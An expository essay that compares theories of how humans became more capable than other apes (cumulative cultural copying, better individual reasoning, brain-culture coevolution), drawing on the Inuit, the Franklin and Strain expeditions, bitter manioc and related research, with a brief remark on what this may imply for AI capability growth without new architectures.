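# Cultural copying as the source of human capability, and what it implies for growth without new architectures

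## Copying, cumulative culture and brain architecture: the terms of the question

The copying account is one theory of how humans became so much more capable than other apes. Its best-known proponents, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson, hold that human ancestors came to learn from one another with unusual accuracy, and that useful practices then built up over many generations. In the strong form of the account, all this happened in brains organised much like those of other primates. In rival theories, the difference comes from better individual minds, or from brains and culture driving each other's growth.

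All of these theories address the same puzzle. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. That is a short time for evolution. Ants, as the philosopher Joseph Heath points out in *Harari vs. Henrich*, have had 150 million years to acquire their specialities. Yet humans and chimpanzees now differ enormously in capability, meaning the range of tasks that an individual or a population can carry out. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while people build cities and send probes to other planets. The gap opened before farming and industry, when human foragers settled most of the land habitats on Earth, from Arctic tundra to Australian desert. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, contrast this success with the limits of individual humans, who are slow, weak and bad at climbing, cannot tell poisonous plants from edible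 ones by instinct, and depend on cooked food but have no innate knowledge of how to make fire.

### The vocabulary of copying

An arrow needs a straight shaft, a point, a binding to hold the point on and feathers to steady its flight, and some peoples add poison. A young hunter who whittles sticks alone until one flies straight is learning by trial and error. Social learning is learning influenced by another individual, who may act in view of the learner, teach, or leave behind something he or she has made. A boy who watches his uncle bind a point learns socially, and so does a boy who finds a lost arrow and studies it.

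Imitation means copying the actions another individual performs. A boy who imitates his uncle making an arrow holds the shaft at the same height over the fire and winds the binding in the same direction, whether or not he can see a reason for either. Emulation means seeing someone achieve a result and working out one's own way to achieve it. A boy who emulates sees that a feathered shaft flies well and finds his own method of attaching the feathers. According to the 2025 commentary *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, chimpanzees tend to emulate, watching what a tool does to its target and then working out by trial and error how to grip it and strike with it. The difference is one of degree, since apes can also copy bodily movements, though less accurately than children, and people emulate as well as imitate.

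Emulation may work nearly as well as imitation for making a simple arrow. In some crafts, though, people can't learn enough of the method from the finished object. Chudek and colleagues cite research in which modern adults with a finished stone tool in hand and no time limit still could not match the work of expert toolmakers.

Copying accuracy, which the literature calls transmission fidelity, is the chance that a learner reproduces a practice well enough to pass it on. Imitation and teaching can both raise it. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal when a practice has many steps. Suppose an arrow poison takes ten steps to make and a mistake in any one spoils it. A learner who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will make working poison about 35 per cent of the time. If accuracy at each step rises to 99 per cent, the success rate rises to about 90 per cent.

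Cultural evolution is change in a population's practices and ideas as these vary and people copy them, keeping some and dropping others. Chudek and colleagues illustrate it with arrow length. A novice picks out the three hunters with the best records and cuts his arrow to the average length of theirs. If their arrows measure 74, 78 and 85 centimetres, he cuts his to 79. Luck in hunting and errors in copying keep the lengths varying, so the next novices also have different lengths to choose from. If a best length exists and everyone learns this way, the community's arrows will converge on it under many conditions. This requires neither an understanding of aerodynamics nor exact copying, since the 79-centimetre arrow matches none of the three it was based on.

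Cumulative culture consists of practices improved over many generations until no individual could have invented them alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce it to four conditions: someone changes a practice, others learn the change socially, the change makes the practice work better, and the cycle repeats, producing successive improvements. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced, but the tradition did not meet the last condition because it developed no further.

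These four conditions are weaker than the definition they are meant to capture. A practice could improve several times and still be something one clever person could invent, and homing pigeons have met all four conditions in an experiment on flight routes. Boyd and Richerson require a product that no single person could devise. The copying account needs this stronger definition, because a practice that one person could invent alone can be explained without a long history of copying.

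Genetic evolution is change in the frequency of inherited DNA variants over generations, through selection and chance. Mutation supplies new variants. Those whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common, though chance also removes some useful variants and spreads some useless ones, especially in small populations. Genes, like practices, therefore meet the three requirements that Chudek and colleagues give for adaptive evolution: individuals differ, the differences pass on, and some variants spread better than others. A gene variant that strengthens the shoulder can reach only its carriers' descendants and takes many lifetimes to become common, whereas a better way of binding an arrowhead can reach a neighbour, or a rival's children, within a season. Genetic and cultural evolution also affect each other. In several populations that took up herding, for example, genetic evolution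 spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood.

### Size and architecture, person and population

Much of the dispute depends on the distinctions between brain size and brain architecture, and between what one person can work out and what a population knows how to do.

Brain architecture means the kinds of parts a brain has and how they are connected. Architecture and size can change independently, so a brain can grow and gain neurons while keeping the same parts in the same arrangement. Size is also an unreliable guide to capability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than an ape's, but made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Size and architecture are hard to separate in fossils, because a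 skull gives the volume of the brain fairly directly but preserves only an impression of its outer surface and none of the wiring. The claim that the human brain changed enormously may mean that it roughly tripled in volume, which is not in doubt, or that it acquired new kinds of parts or connections, which is a separate question and needs comparisons with living primates.

The line between person and population is easier to see. Chudek and colleagues ask the reader to imagine landing in the Ituri Forest of central Africa with nineteen friends and no equipment, competing against twenty capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica. They expect that more monkeys than people would be alive after six months. Something close to the human half of this test happened in 1822, when Alexander Pearce and seven other men escaped from a prison camp in Tasmania. They spent three months in a green forest with a steel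 axe, but fed themselves only by stealing from the Aboriginal inhabitants and eating one another. Aboriginal foragers had lived in that environment for at least 35,000 years.

These stories are imperfect evidence about the unaided mind, because the convicts had grown up absorbing a culture that was useless in the forest, and starving people have little time for experiments. The stories do show that local knowledge can count for more than general intelligence. Boyd and Richerson, quoted by Mesoudi and Thornton, make the same point with successful foragers. The same human brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay, each with tools and skills the others lack. An arrow-maker's ability is thus partly her own and partly her community's, so a comparison between an ordinary adult and a chimpanzee reflects cultural inheritance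 as well as brains. Something in the individual matters too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human household does not grow up to make arrows, but the theories disagree about what that something is.

### The main dates

The dates below follow recent work. "Hominin" means any species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

- Split from the chimpanzee line: 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimated this range from differences in DNA.
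- First known stone tools: about 3.3 million years ago, at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya. The review by Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, also gives a statistical estimate that allows for undiscovered sites, and it puts the first deliberately flaked tools near 3.9 million years ago.
- Main growth in brain size: from about 2 million years ago, the start of sustained growth in the record that Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) review in *Through Time and Across Traits*. Volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to 1,350 or more in *Homo sapiens*. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the later ones.
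- First *Homo sapiens*: a little over 300,000 years ago, on the evidence of fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, describe older Moroccan fossils, from about 773,000 years ago, that appear to lie near the root of the species.
- Farming: 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, the range that Longman and Shaw (2025) give in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* for the domestication of plants and animals.
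- Writing: about 3350 to 3000 BC, in the city of Uruk in southern Iraq.
- Industry: the late 1700s, in Britain.

Farming, writing and industry all appeared in the last 4 per cent of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Brains did not grow in that time, and Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that they have shrunk somewhat since the end of the last ice age. Growth in brain size therefore cannot explain the most recent gains in capability. The cause of the earlier gains is harder to identify, because tools and brains were both changing for most of the past two million years, and we cannot tell from dates alone which was driving the other.

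### The account in four steps

1. Copying became reliable. Learners began to reproduce practices accurately enough for those practices to outlive their inventors. Heath stresses that children copy even what they do not understand, so a procedure can grow more complicated than any of its users could work out.
2. Practices then accumulated. Each generation started from what the last one knew, added a few improvements and passed on the result. An arrow came to combine shaft, point, feathers and poison, though no single person had designed the whole.
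3. This search ran faster than genetic evolution. Every slip, deliberate change or borrowed idea was a trial of a new variant, and people could take up the successes within a lifetime instead of waiting for the carriers of a useful gene to out-reproduce everyone else.
4. Brain architecture changed little meanwhile. The brains that learned to farm, write and build engines had much the same kinds of parts, connected in much the same way, as those of other primates.

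A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that practices accumulated but thinking that new wiring in the brain made accurate copying possible. The account's supporters are least united on the claim about architecture, since Chudek and colleagues hold that culture, once it had begun to accumulate, drove further genetic change. Growth in brain size is a separate matter and is compatible with the account. In Henrich's version, as Heath summarises it, the growing stock of culture made the benefits of large brains outweigh their drawbacks, because there was more to learn. Heath adds that none of these claims is settled science.

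The account matters for forecasts of AI. If human capability rose this far while brain architecture hardly changed, AI systems might also gain capability quickly without new architectures, meaning new designs for the layers and connections of their neural networks.

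## The case that copying made humans capable

Michael Tomasello's *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) opens with an argument about time. Humans and chimpanzees split 6 million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Tomasello saw only ordinary ape intelligence until 2 million years ago, and no dramatic sign of distinctively human thinking until the last 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. Yet in that time people acquired complex tools, symbolic communication and social institutions.

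Tomasello writes that "there simply has not been enough time" for genetic variation and selection to have created the human skills "one by one". *Books* (2005), a biologist's blog review of the first chapter, quotes the passage at length. He rejects a history in which selection built separate faculties for tools, symbols and institutions, but his own account still needs one genetic adaptation, the ability to understand other people as beings with intentions and minds like one's own. A child with that ability can see what an adult is trying to do with a tool, and so can learn the purpose along with the motion. He attributes the rest to cultural transmission, which he calls the only known biological mechanism that works fast enough. Apes could already deal with space, objects, quantities and social relationships, and culture reworked those abilities over thousands of years. In his view, a child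 with a normal brain who grew up alone on a desert island would lack the usual human skills.

Tomasello argues by elimination, so his case depends on how firmly he can rule out the alternative. The passage gives no figure for how long selection needs to build one mental skill, and the reviewer in *Books* doubted that 6 million years was too short. Small changes in regulatory genes, which control when and where other genes are active, can reorganise a growing brain, so the 99 per cent genetic similarity that Tomasello cites is a poor guide to how far two brains differ. Selection can also speed up when a species changes its own surroundings. If some people speak well, everyone's children gain more from learning language quickly. Selection can also work on many traits at once. The reviewer still thought a single change in brain development likely. Tomasello's argument is persuasive for the last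 few thousand generations, but it does not show that only one important genetic change occurred in the millions of years before them.

### The cultural niche

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) base their argument less on timing than on how people make a living. The people who left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago were tropical foragers. Their descendants reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, crossing steppe where the temperature stayed near −20 °C for months. Genes changed a little from place to place, but most of the adjustment was cultural. Boyd and colleagues reject the popular explanation that people are clever enough to work out how to live anywhere. They accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but argue that no one is nearly smart enough to do that.

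They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, then describe what the Inuit there knew. Winter clothes needed the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. Snow houses had entrance tunnels lower than the living space to hold in heat, and could be 10 to 20 °C inside. There were no trees to burn, so people carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat.

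The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler to make the body of a bow. When an archer draws a bow, the side facing him compresses and the side facing away stretches. These materials withstand compression better than stretching, so a short bow made from them tends to break. The Inuit solved this problem by lashing a web of sinew, which is strong under tension, along the side that stretches.

Nobody needs to have reasoned this out, as with the novice who averages three good hunters' arrows. Boyd and colleagues add that the process can work even when learners copy useless features too. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the plait of its sinew, although only the plait makes a difference. If enough learners do this, the better plait spreads and the other two features just add noise. A learner who copies the shape of one good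 bowyer's bow and the plait of another's may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without inventing anything. In mathematical models, copying that only saves the copiers effort leaves the population no better adapted, so copying must also help the population find better practices in some way like this.

A documented case from West Greenland shows the mixture of intention and accident. Inuit hunters there could not fire guns from kayaks because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged board to his stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but they made it badly and hid their versions below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to steady the kayak, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a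 proper keel. Reimer's experiment was deliberate, but the crucial improvement was an accident that depended on hunters copying a device that did not yet work well.

Practices that arise this way can work without anyone understanding why. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of maize. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to the meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise extract from the grain, and so prevents pellagra. Cooks told researchers that the ash was just their custom and was not necessary. Europeans and their descendants adopted maize without the alkali treatment. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, an essay on Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), puts the toll in America at three million cases of deficiency and up to 100,000 deaths. Researchers did not identify the missing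 vitamin until 1937.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

*The Secret of Our Success* makes the fullest case that copying made humans capable, and its best-known evidence is about lost explorers. The men in two of the examples were handpicked and well supplied, so they are a better test of unaided intelligence than the escaped convicts in Tasmania.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in 1846. When supplies ran low the men left on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, and perhaps also of lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik people had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat".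 The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the passage.

The two expeditions make an unusually good comparison because both took European crews to the same island, but they differed in more than their willingness to learn. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen had six companions. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and even a hundred skilled hunters might have starved on the island.

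Henrich's tropical example is Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who in 1854 led 27 experienced frontiersmen across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another that worked. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts whose acid damaged their teeth, although monkeys lived well in the same forest. After the party separated, the groups tried to signal with gunshots, but nobody heard them because high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest. The Cuna used drums for this. Six men had died by the time a British survey party, with Cuna canoes and guides, found the rest.

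These stories may be a biased sample, because writers are more likely to choose expeditions that ended in disaster than ones where a lost party learned to fish and walked home. Starving explorers, like the Tasmanian convicts, are also poorly placed to experiment. Some of Henrich's other examples are open to doubt. Naskapi hunters in Labrador read cracks in a heated shoulder bone to decide where to look for caribou. Henrich suggests that they were in effect choosing at random, which would stop the caribou from learning the hunters' habits. Anthropologists who examined the practice replied that the hunters do not randomise and that they steer the result by personal choice.

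Boyd and colleagues' second kind of evidence avoids most of these problems because it concerns people in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows or fish spears, so they could not hunt caribou and took few of the char that filled their streams. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew again. Their new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, not slender like those of nearby West Greenland, as one would expect if they had copied the newcomers.

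*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a similar but slower loss in Tasmania, where people lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over some 8,000 years. The Polar Inuit case is more telling, because people took the tools back so quickly that they must have wanted them. It is still a single small community with few potential inventors, and a count of all stranded parties, including those that coped, would better answer the objection that the cases were selected. But the Polar Inuit were at home, had decades to experiment and knew what they were trying to make, so the usual excuses for Franklin and Strain don't apply to them.

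### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy South American root that grows well in poor soil. Its bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to cause goitre and nerve damage in people who eat them for years. The root holds the cyanide in a chemically bound form. Grating breaks open the cells and lets an enzyme in the plant free the cyanide, which then escapes into the air and the washing water.

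The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon take several days to process bitter manioc. *Book Review* quotes a passage from Henrich's book that describes the steps. Women scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but must let the fibre and starch stand for two more days before baking and eating them. The work takes up about a quarter of a woman's day. Populations in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic poisoning.

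Henrich then imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to find out which steps she needs. The obvious purpose of the work is to remove the bitter taste. She tries just boiling the roots, and this removes the bitterness and prevents the stomach pains and vomiting that a badly prepared meal can cause. As far as she can tell, the short method works, and it leaves more time for her children. When her family falls ill years later, she has no reason to connect the illness to the change in cooking. She is also unlikely to have learned from her neighbours' mistakes, since the full procedure works and she would rarely have seen anyone with the disease. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that a user cannot readily infer what each step does, so a learner does better here by copying every step than by working out for herself which ones to keep.

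The Portuguese created something like a test in the early 1600s, when they carried manioc to West Africa but not the method of preparing it. The crop spread widely because it survives drought and yields well. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning from manioc is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some communities have developed effective methods, which are spreading slowly, but others use methods that leave much of the cyanide in place or even increase it.

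The African evidence has other possible explanations. Farmers may know that a shortcut is risky and take it because they are hungry or short of time. Amazonian peoples might have evolved some tolerance of cyanide, though that is a guess. The poison is also not always slow. A badly prepared meal of bitter manioc can make people sick within hours, so early growers had some warning. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *Reason isn't magic* retells the story with Amazonians who "figured out" how to leach out the poison over probably hundreds of years, which could have involved any mix of observation and luck. Henrich's example is convincing on a narrower point, that a person can learn from others in childhood what capable farmers across a continent did not reliably rediscover in centuries. The copying account needs that point, but it does not require the inventors to have worked without understanding.

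### What made the copying reliable

An account of human capability based on inherited know-how must also explain why only humans built up so much of it. Tomasello attributed this to one new mental ability. Henrich now warns against any such "magic bullet". He proposes that a change in ecological conditions, well over a million years ago, allowed practices to start accumulating in an ancestral primate without a genetic change coming first.

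The economist Robin Hanson argues that the key human advantage over chimpanzees was the accumulation of insights through culture. He made this argument in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of a 2011 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had cited human dominance over chimpanzees as evidence that a better brain design can bring enormous gains. Language made culture more precise and portable, so people could pass on practices accurately and spread them to new places. Free hands and wide ranges gave humans more use for what they learned. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but in Hanson's view culture brings only minor benefits until its support passes a threshold. Small differences in the supporting abilities could therefore lead to a huge difference in what two species achieve.

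Hanson also argues from population history that whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the land could support grow faster, without raising it immediately. Farming and industry followed the same pattern. He infers that all three changes consisted mainly of better ways to spread innovations. This inference is uncertain, because greater individual inventiveness would also produce faster growth without an immediate jump.

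Eight years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described the basic mechanism as sitting next to someone, watching what they do and trying to do it too. That takes good observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands. Speech takes a mouth that can make many distinct sounds. He sees each as a modest improvement on something chimpanzees already have. He reads the brain evidence the same way, as "mostly a matter of relevant emphasis of different parts" rather than a fundamental restructuring.

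Hanson says he is reporting other people's research here, and he told AI Impacts that the indications he had heard about might be wrong. His view would shift if researchers found a big architectural difference between human and other primate brains that they had missed, or some more fundamental new capability, perhaps an extra mechanism for handling abstractions. He also pointed out that a computer program of 100,000 lines may spend 90 per cent of its running time on 100 of them. In a brain, where all the parts run at once, the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90 per cent of the volume, and the rest would be small and easy to overlook but still essential. By that reasoning, even if most of a human brain closely matches most of a chimpanzee's, a small new part could still matter a great deal.

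The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes even less to genes than Hanson does. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, agree that cumulative culture explains human success, but question his view that the abilities behind cultural learning, such as imitation and reading other minds, are products of genetic evolution. They argue that if culture can produce kayaks, it might also produce ways of thinking. Heyes calls these culturally produced ways of thinking cognitive gadgets, as opposed to instincts. Fluent reading, for example, is a specialised mental skill that feels automatic, yet writing is far too recent for genes to have built that skill, and each child learns it from other people. Heyes thinks imitation develops in much the same way. In her view, genes provide only a "starter kit" that differs from a chimpanzee's in degree, not in kind: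 a tolerant temperament, a tendency to pay attention to other people, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control one's own thinking.

Two findings about children support her. A 2016 study tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age and found no evidence of imitation at any of these ages. A smaller study in 1977 had reported that newborns copy facial gestures, which would suggest an inborn ability. A study of two-year-old twins attributed 42 per cent of the variation in imitative ability to the twins' shared environment, 28 per cent to each twin's own experiences, and 30 per cent to genes.

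These studies remove one good reason for thinking that imitation is innate, but they do not show that culture produces it. An inherited ability can appear well after birth, as adult teeth do. The twin figures describe differences between children, and if all children inherited the same basic capacity to imitate, those differences would come mainly from experience anyway.

Clarke and Heyes also give a reason to doubt that imitation, the copying of bodily movements, is central to human capability. A person learning to make stone tools needs to know at what angle and how hard to strike one stone with another. She can learn this by watching, then find the right arm movements through practice. Copying movements matters for rituals and gestures, but they think only a small fraction of cultural practices depend on it. If they are right, accurately copying what happens to the objects may be enough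 for most technology.

### Whether social learning is enough

Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, accept that social learning is important but think that the attention it receives has hidden other causes. Many animals learn from one another, some through simple association. Bumblebees, for example, come to associate the presence of other bees with food, and then prefer flowers where they have seen other bees. In one experiment, a technique for pulling a string to get a reward spread from a single trained bee to most of the foragers in its colony. The bees could pass on a practice, but they lacked a supply of new ones, since almost no bee discovered the technique unaided.

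Singh and colleagues list several more requirements for practices that improve over generations. Learners must be flexible enough to drop a familiar method for a better one, and willing to work on skills whose benefits come late. In the New Guinean village of Langda, apprentices begin making stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level, and Ache hunters in Paraguay do not shoot their best until about 40. Someone who cared only about immediate needs would be unlikely to finish such training, so the ability to imagine the future may matter as much as the ability to copy. Human teachers also use eye contact and exaggerated movement to show that a demonstration is meant for the learner. Finally, people have to meet often enough for a practice to survive, which depends on the population as well as on individual minds.

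Supporters of the copying account can accept much of this. The young Greenlanders who hid their rudders made a useful discovery by accident, and a learner who combines features of two people's bows can produce something new without insight. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, argue that cultural evolution has moved much of human thinking from the individual to the community or network, so inventiveness is partly a product of copying. Henrich's recent account of how accumulation began includes cognitive and social conditions as well as ecological ones.

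Boyd and colleagues reply more directly to the argument about flexible thinking. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far better problem solvers than opossums, yet none of these animals lives in nearly as wide a range of habitats as humans do. Flexibility varies widely across species without producing a human-like result, whereas humans are far better than even their closest relatives at learning from others. This is good evidence that flexibility alone does not explain human capability. It is weaker evidence against Singh and colleagues, who think the causes work in combination. Flexibility may bring its full benefit only in a species that also copies accurately. Apes and monkeys do not copy as well as people do, so comparing them cannot show how much flexibility contributes in such a species.

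## The case for better individual minds, and the case that brains and culture grew together

Boyd and colleagues compared humans only with animals that copy less well, so their comparison does not rule out that human minds improved first and copying became valuable because people then had more worth copying. A third position is that neither came first, because small gains in culture favoured better brains, which in turn allowed more culture.

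The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives the best-known version of the better-minds theory. In 1870, Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, asked why foragers have brains that can learn mathematics and law when neither would have helped their ancestors survive. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker answers that foraging already demanded powerful reasoning, and that people later applied the same abilities to abstract subjects.

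### Reasoning as a way of getting food

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term "cognitive niche" in 1987. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. Predators and grazers evolve ways around these defences, the defences then improve, and each round takes many generations. A person who can reason about cause and effect may get around a defence within days, by building a trap or soaking a root, while the animal or plant can respond only through genetic evolution.

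Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance, which smokes heavily, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. On one hunt they had dug several holes and found nothing when a man knotted the end of a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. His companions marked the spot where they heard it. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the ground to show where the tunnel ran, and they found the armadillo in the next hole they dug.

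Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The hunt is good evidence that foragers think hard about cause and effect, but poor evidence of how far such thinking would take them without the inherited part. The vine was useful only to people who already knew how to find a burrow and fill it with smoke.

In Pinker's theory, practical know-how, cooperation with non-relatives and grammatical language evolved together, each making the other two more valuable. Someone who explains how to catch fish keeps that knowledge, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Language therefore lets people do each other large favours while giving up very little, and cooperation between non-relatives depends on such favours. Cooperation supports language in return, because nobody gains by sharing knowledge with an enemy. Pinker suggests that hominins began to evolve these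 abilities because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate some meat and lived in groups.

Pinker explains the human capacity for science and law through metaphor. English speakers use the same verb when a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul and when a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00. He takes this as evidence that people can apply their reasoning about space to time, ownership and other abstract subjects. In his view, people needed no new mental faculty for science, but they did need long schooling and a history of discoveries. Pinker thus agrees with the copying account about the most recent gains in capability, but he considers it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in the origin of the mind that made them.

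The theory also predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and cooperation will show signs of past selection in the human line. One of Pinker's examples is *FOXP2*, a gene that causes trouble with speech and grammar when damaged. The human version differs in two places from that of the great apes, which geneticists had interpreted as evidence of selection. Findings like this would be evidence against the view that genes changed only the overall size of the brain, but they cannot show that better minds came before culture, because a growing stock of useful practices would also have favoured people who learned and spoke well.

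### Technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) make a narrower claim about tools. They call the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects "technical reasoning". Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see that a saw will cut a board, because in both cases something hard, thin and sharp moves against something softer and thicker. She can also picture the result before she acts. Most people find this knowledge hard to put into words.

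Osiurak and Reynaud accept that no one is smart enough to acquire everything needed to live in any one habitat, but add that everyone is smart enough to acquire each piece of it. They think this ability is the source of cumulative technology, and that social learning is a catalyst that speeds the process up. To show why copying needs understanding, they imagine Einstein explaining relativity. A listener who knew no physics might repeat 1 per cent of the explanation afterwards, and a graduate student 20 per cent, however hard they tried to copy him.

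Osiurak and Reynaud apply the same reasoning to apes. Apes can copy a single mechanical action, or several independent ones in a row, such as twisting a bolt and then spinning a pin. Making a simple spear is harder because the actions depend on one another. The maker strikes a flake to cut down a sapling, then uses the flake to carve it. The researchers suggest that apes cannot copy such a chain because apes do not understand how its parts fit together.

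Their main experimental evidence comes from chains of ten people who each, in turn, tried to make a paper aeroplane that would fly far or build a tall tower out of wire. In some chains people could watch others at work, and in other chains they could give the next person advice. The researchers tested both technical reasoning and how well people understood other minds, and the learners' technical reasoning scores best predicted how much a chain improved under both conditions.

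This result shows that reasoning matters among people who can all copy well, but it cannot show which ability made accumulation possible. Similarly, in a class where every pupil can read, knowledge of the subject may best predict who learns most from a textbook, even though no pupil could learn from it without being able to read.

Brain studies provide a second line of evidence. Patients with damage to the left side of the brain who have trouble using familiar tools tend to have trouble with unfamiliar ones too, and the damage regularly includes a small area of the parietal lobe called PF. The same area becomes active when healthy people watch someone else use a tool. Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) extended this work to toolmaking in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*. They scanned people who watched someone make an object, watched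 someone teach how to make it, or saw only the object at three stages of its making. They expected activity in the brain's technical-reasoning network in all three cases. They found it when people watched teaching and, in part, when they watched the object being made, but not when they saw only the object.

Bluet and colleagues suspect that the last condition did not prompt people to work out how the object was built, because they saw each stage for only a few seconds and could not handle it. This is plausible, but that condition also had the least social content, so it was the best chance to show technical reasoning without a person to copy. *The cortical thickness of the area PF* (2022) links the thickness of the left PF to people's scores on technical tests and suggests that technical reasoning was an evolutionary leap. Differences among living people cannot show whether or when such a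 leap happened.

Osiurak and Reynaud also answer the argument that people copy useless features along with useful ones, as the boy did with his uncle's bow. They say this argument works only if technical reasoning must be perfect. At six months, infants expect any contact with a support to hold an object up, and they correct this belief over the following months. Adults' beliefs about tools can be wrong in similar ways and still lead to improvements. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if mistaken beliefs count as technical reasoning, finding that people misunderstand a tool they have improved is no longer evidence against the theory.

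### A cascade of improvements

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky calls human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains because of a whole series of design improvements rather than one ability, although the two species share about 95 per cent of their genetic material. He suggests that modelling other individuals led to better models of oneself, which made recursive thought (thoughts about thoughts) possible. Recursion allowed language, language created politics, and politics rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. Sexual selection for wit may have followed.

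In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection worked at a steady rate, but each improvement happened to put another large one within reach, so that, in his phrase, "we fell up the stairs". The series never began in chimpanzees. He treats history in the same way, with farming leading to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

Yudkowsky calls the biological sequence an "unoriginal guess" and notes that the order of events is hard to recover from the fossil record. His account is weak evidence about human evolution, because almost any order of improvements would fit it. The general idea is more useful because it shows how ordinary selection could produce a large gap in a short time, which answers Tomasello's argument that there was too little time for many separate genetic changes. Yudkowsky later used this history in arguments about how fast AI might improve.

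### What a clever person cannot rebuild alone

The usual reply to all these versions of the better-minds theory is that a lone clever person still cannot rebuild inherited know-how. The Polar Inuit had human brains, remembered the kayak and needed it, but went without it for forty years. Boyd and colleagues conclude from such cases that superior intelligence is not a sufficient explanation. Similarly, Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that players' reasoning in a computer game was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could in the same time.

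This reply refutes a simple version of the better-minds theory, in which each generation works everything out for itself. It is weaker against Pinker, who gives language a large part in spreading discoveries, and against Osiurak and Reynaud, who accept that no individual could acquire everything. They can argue that inherited know-how is essential and that better thinking allowed people to build it up.

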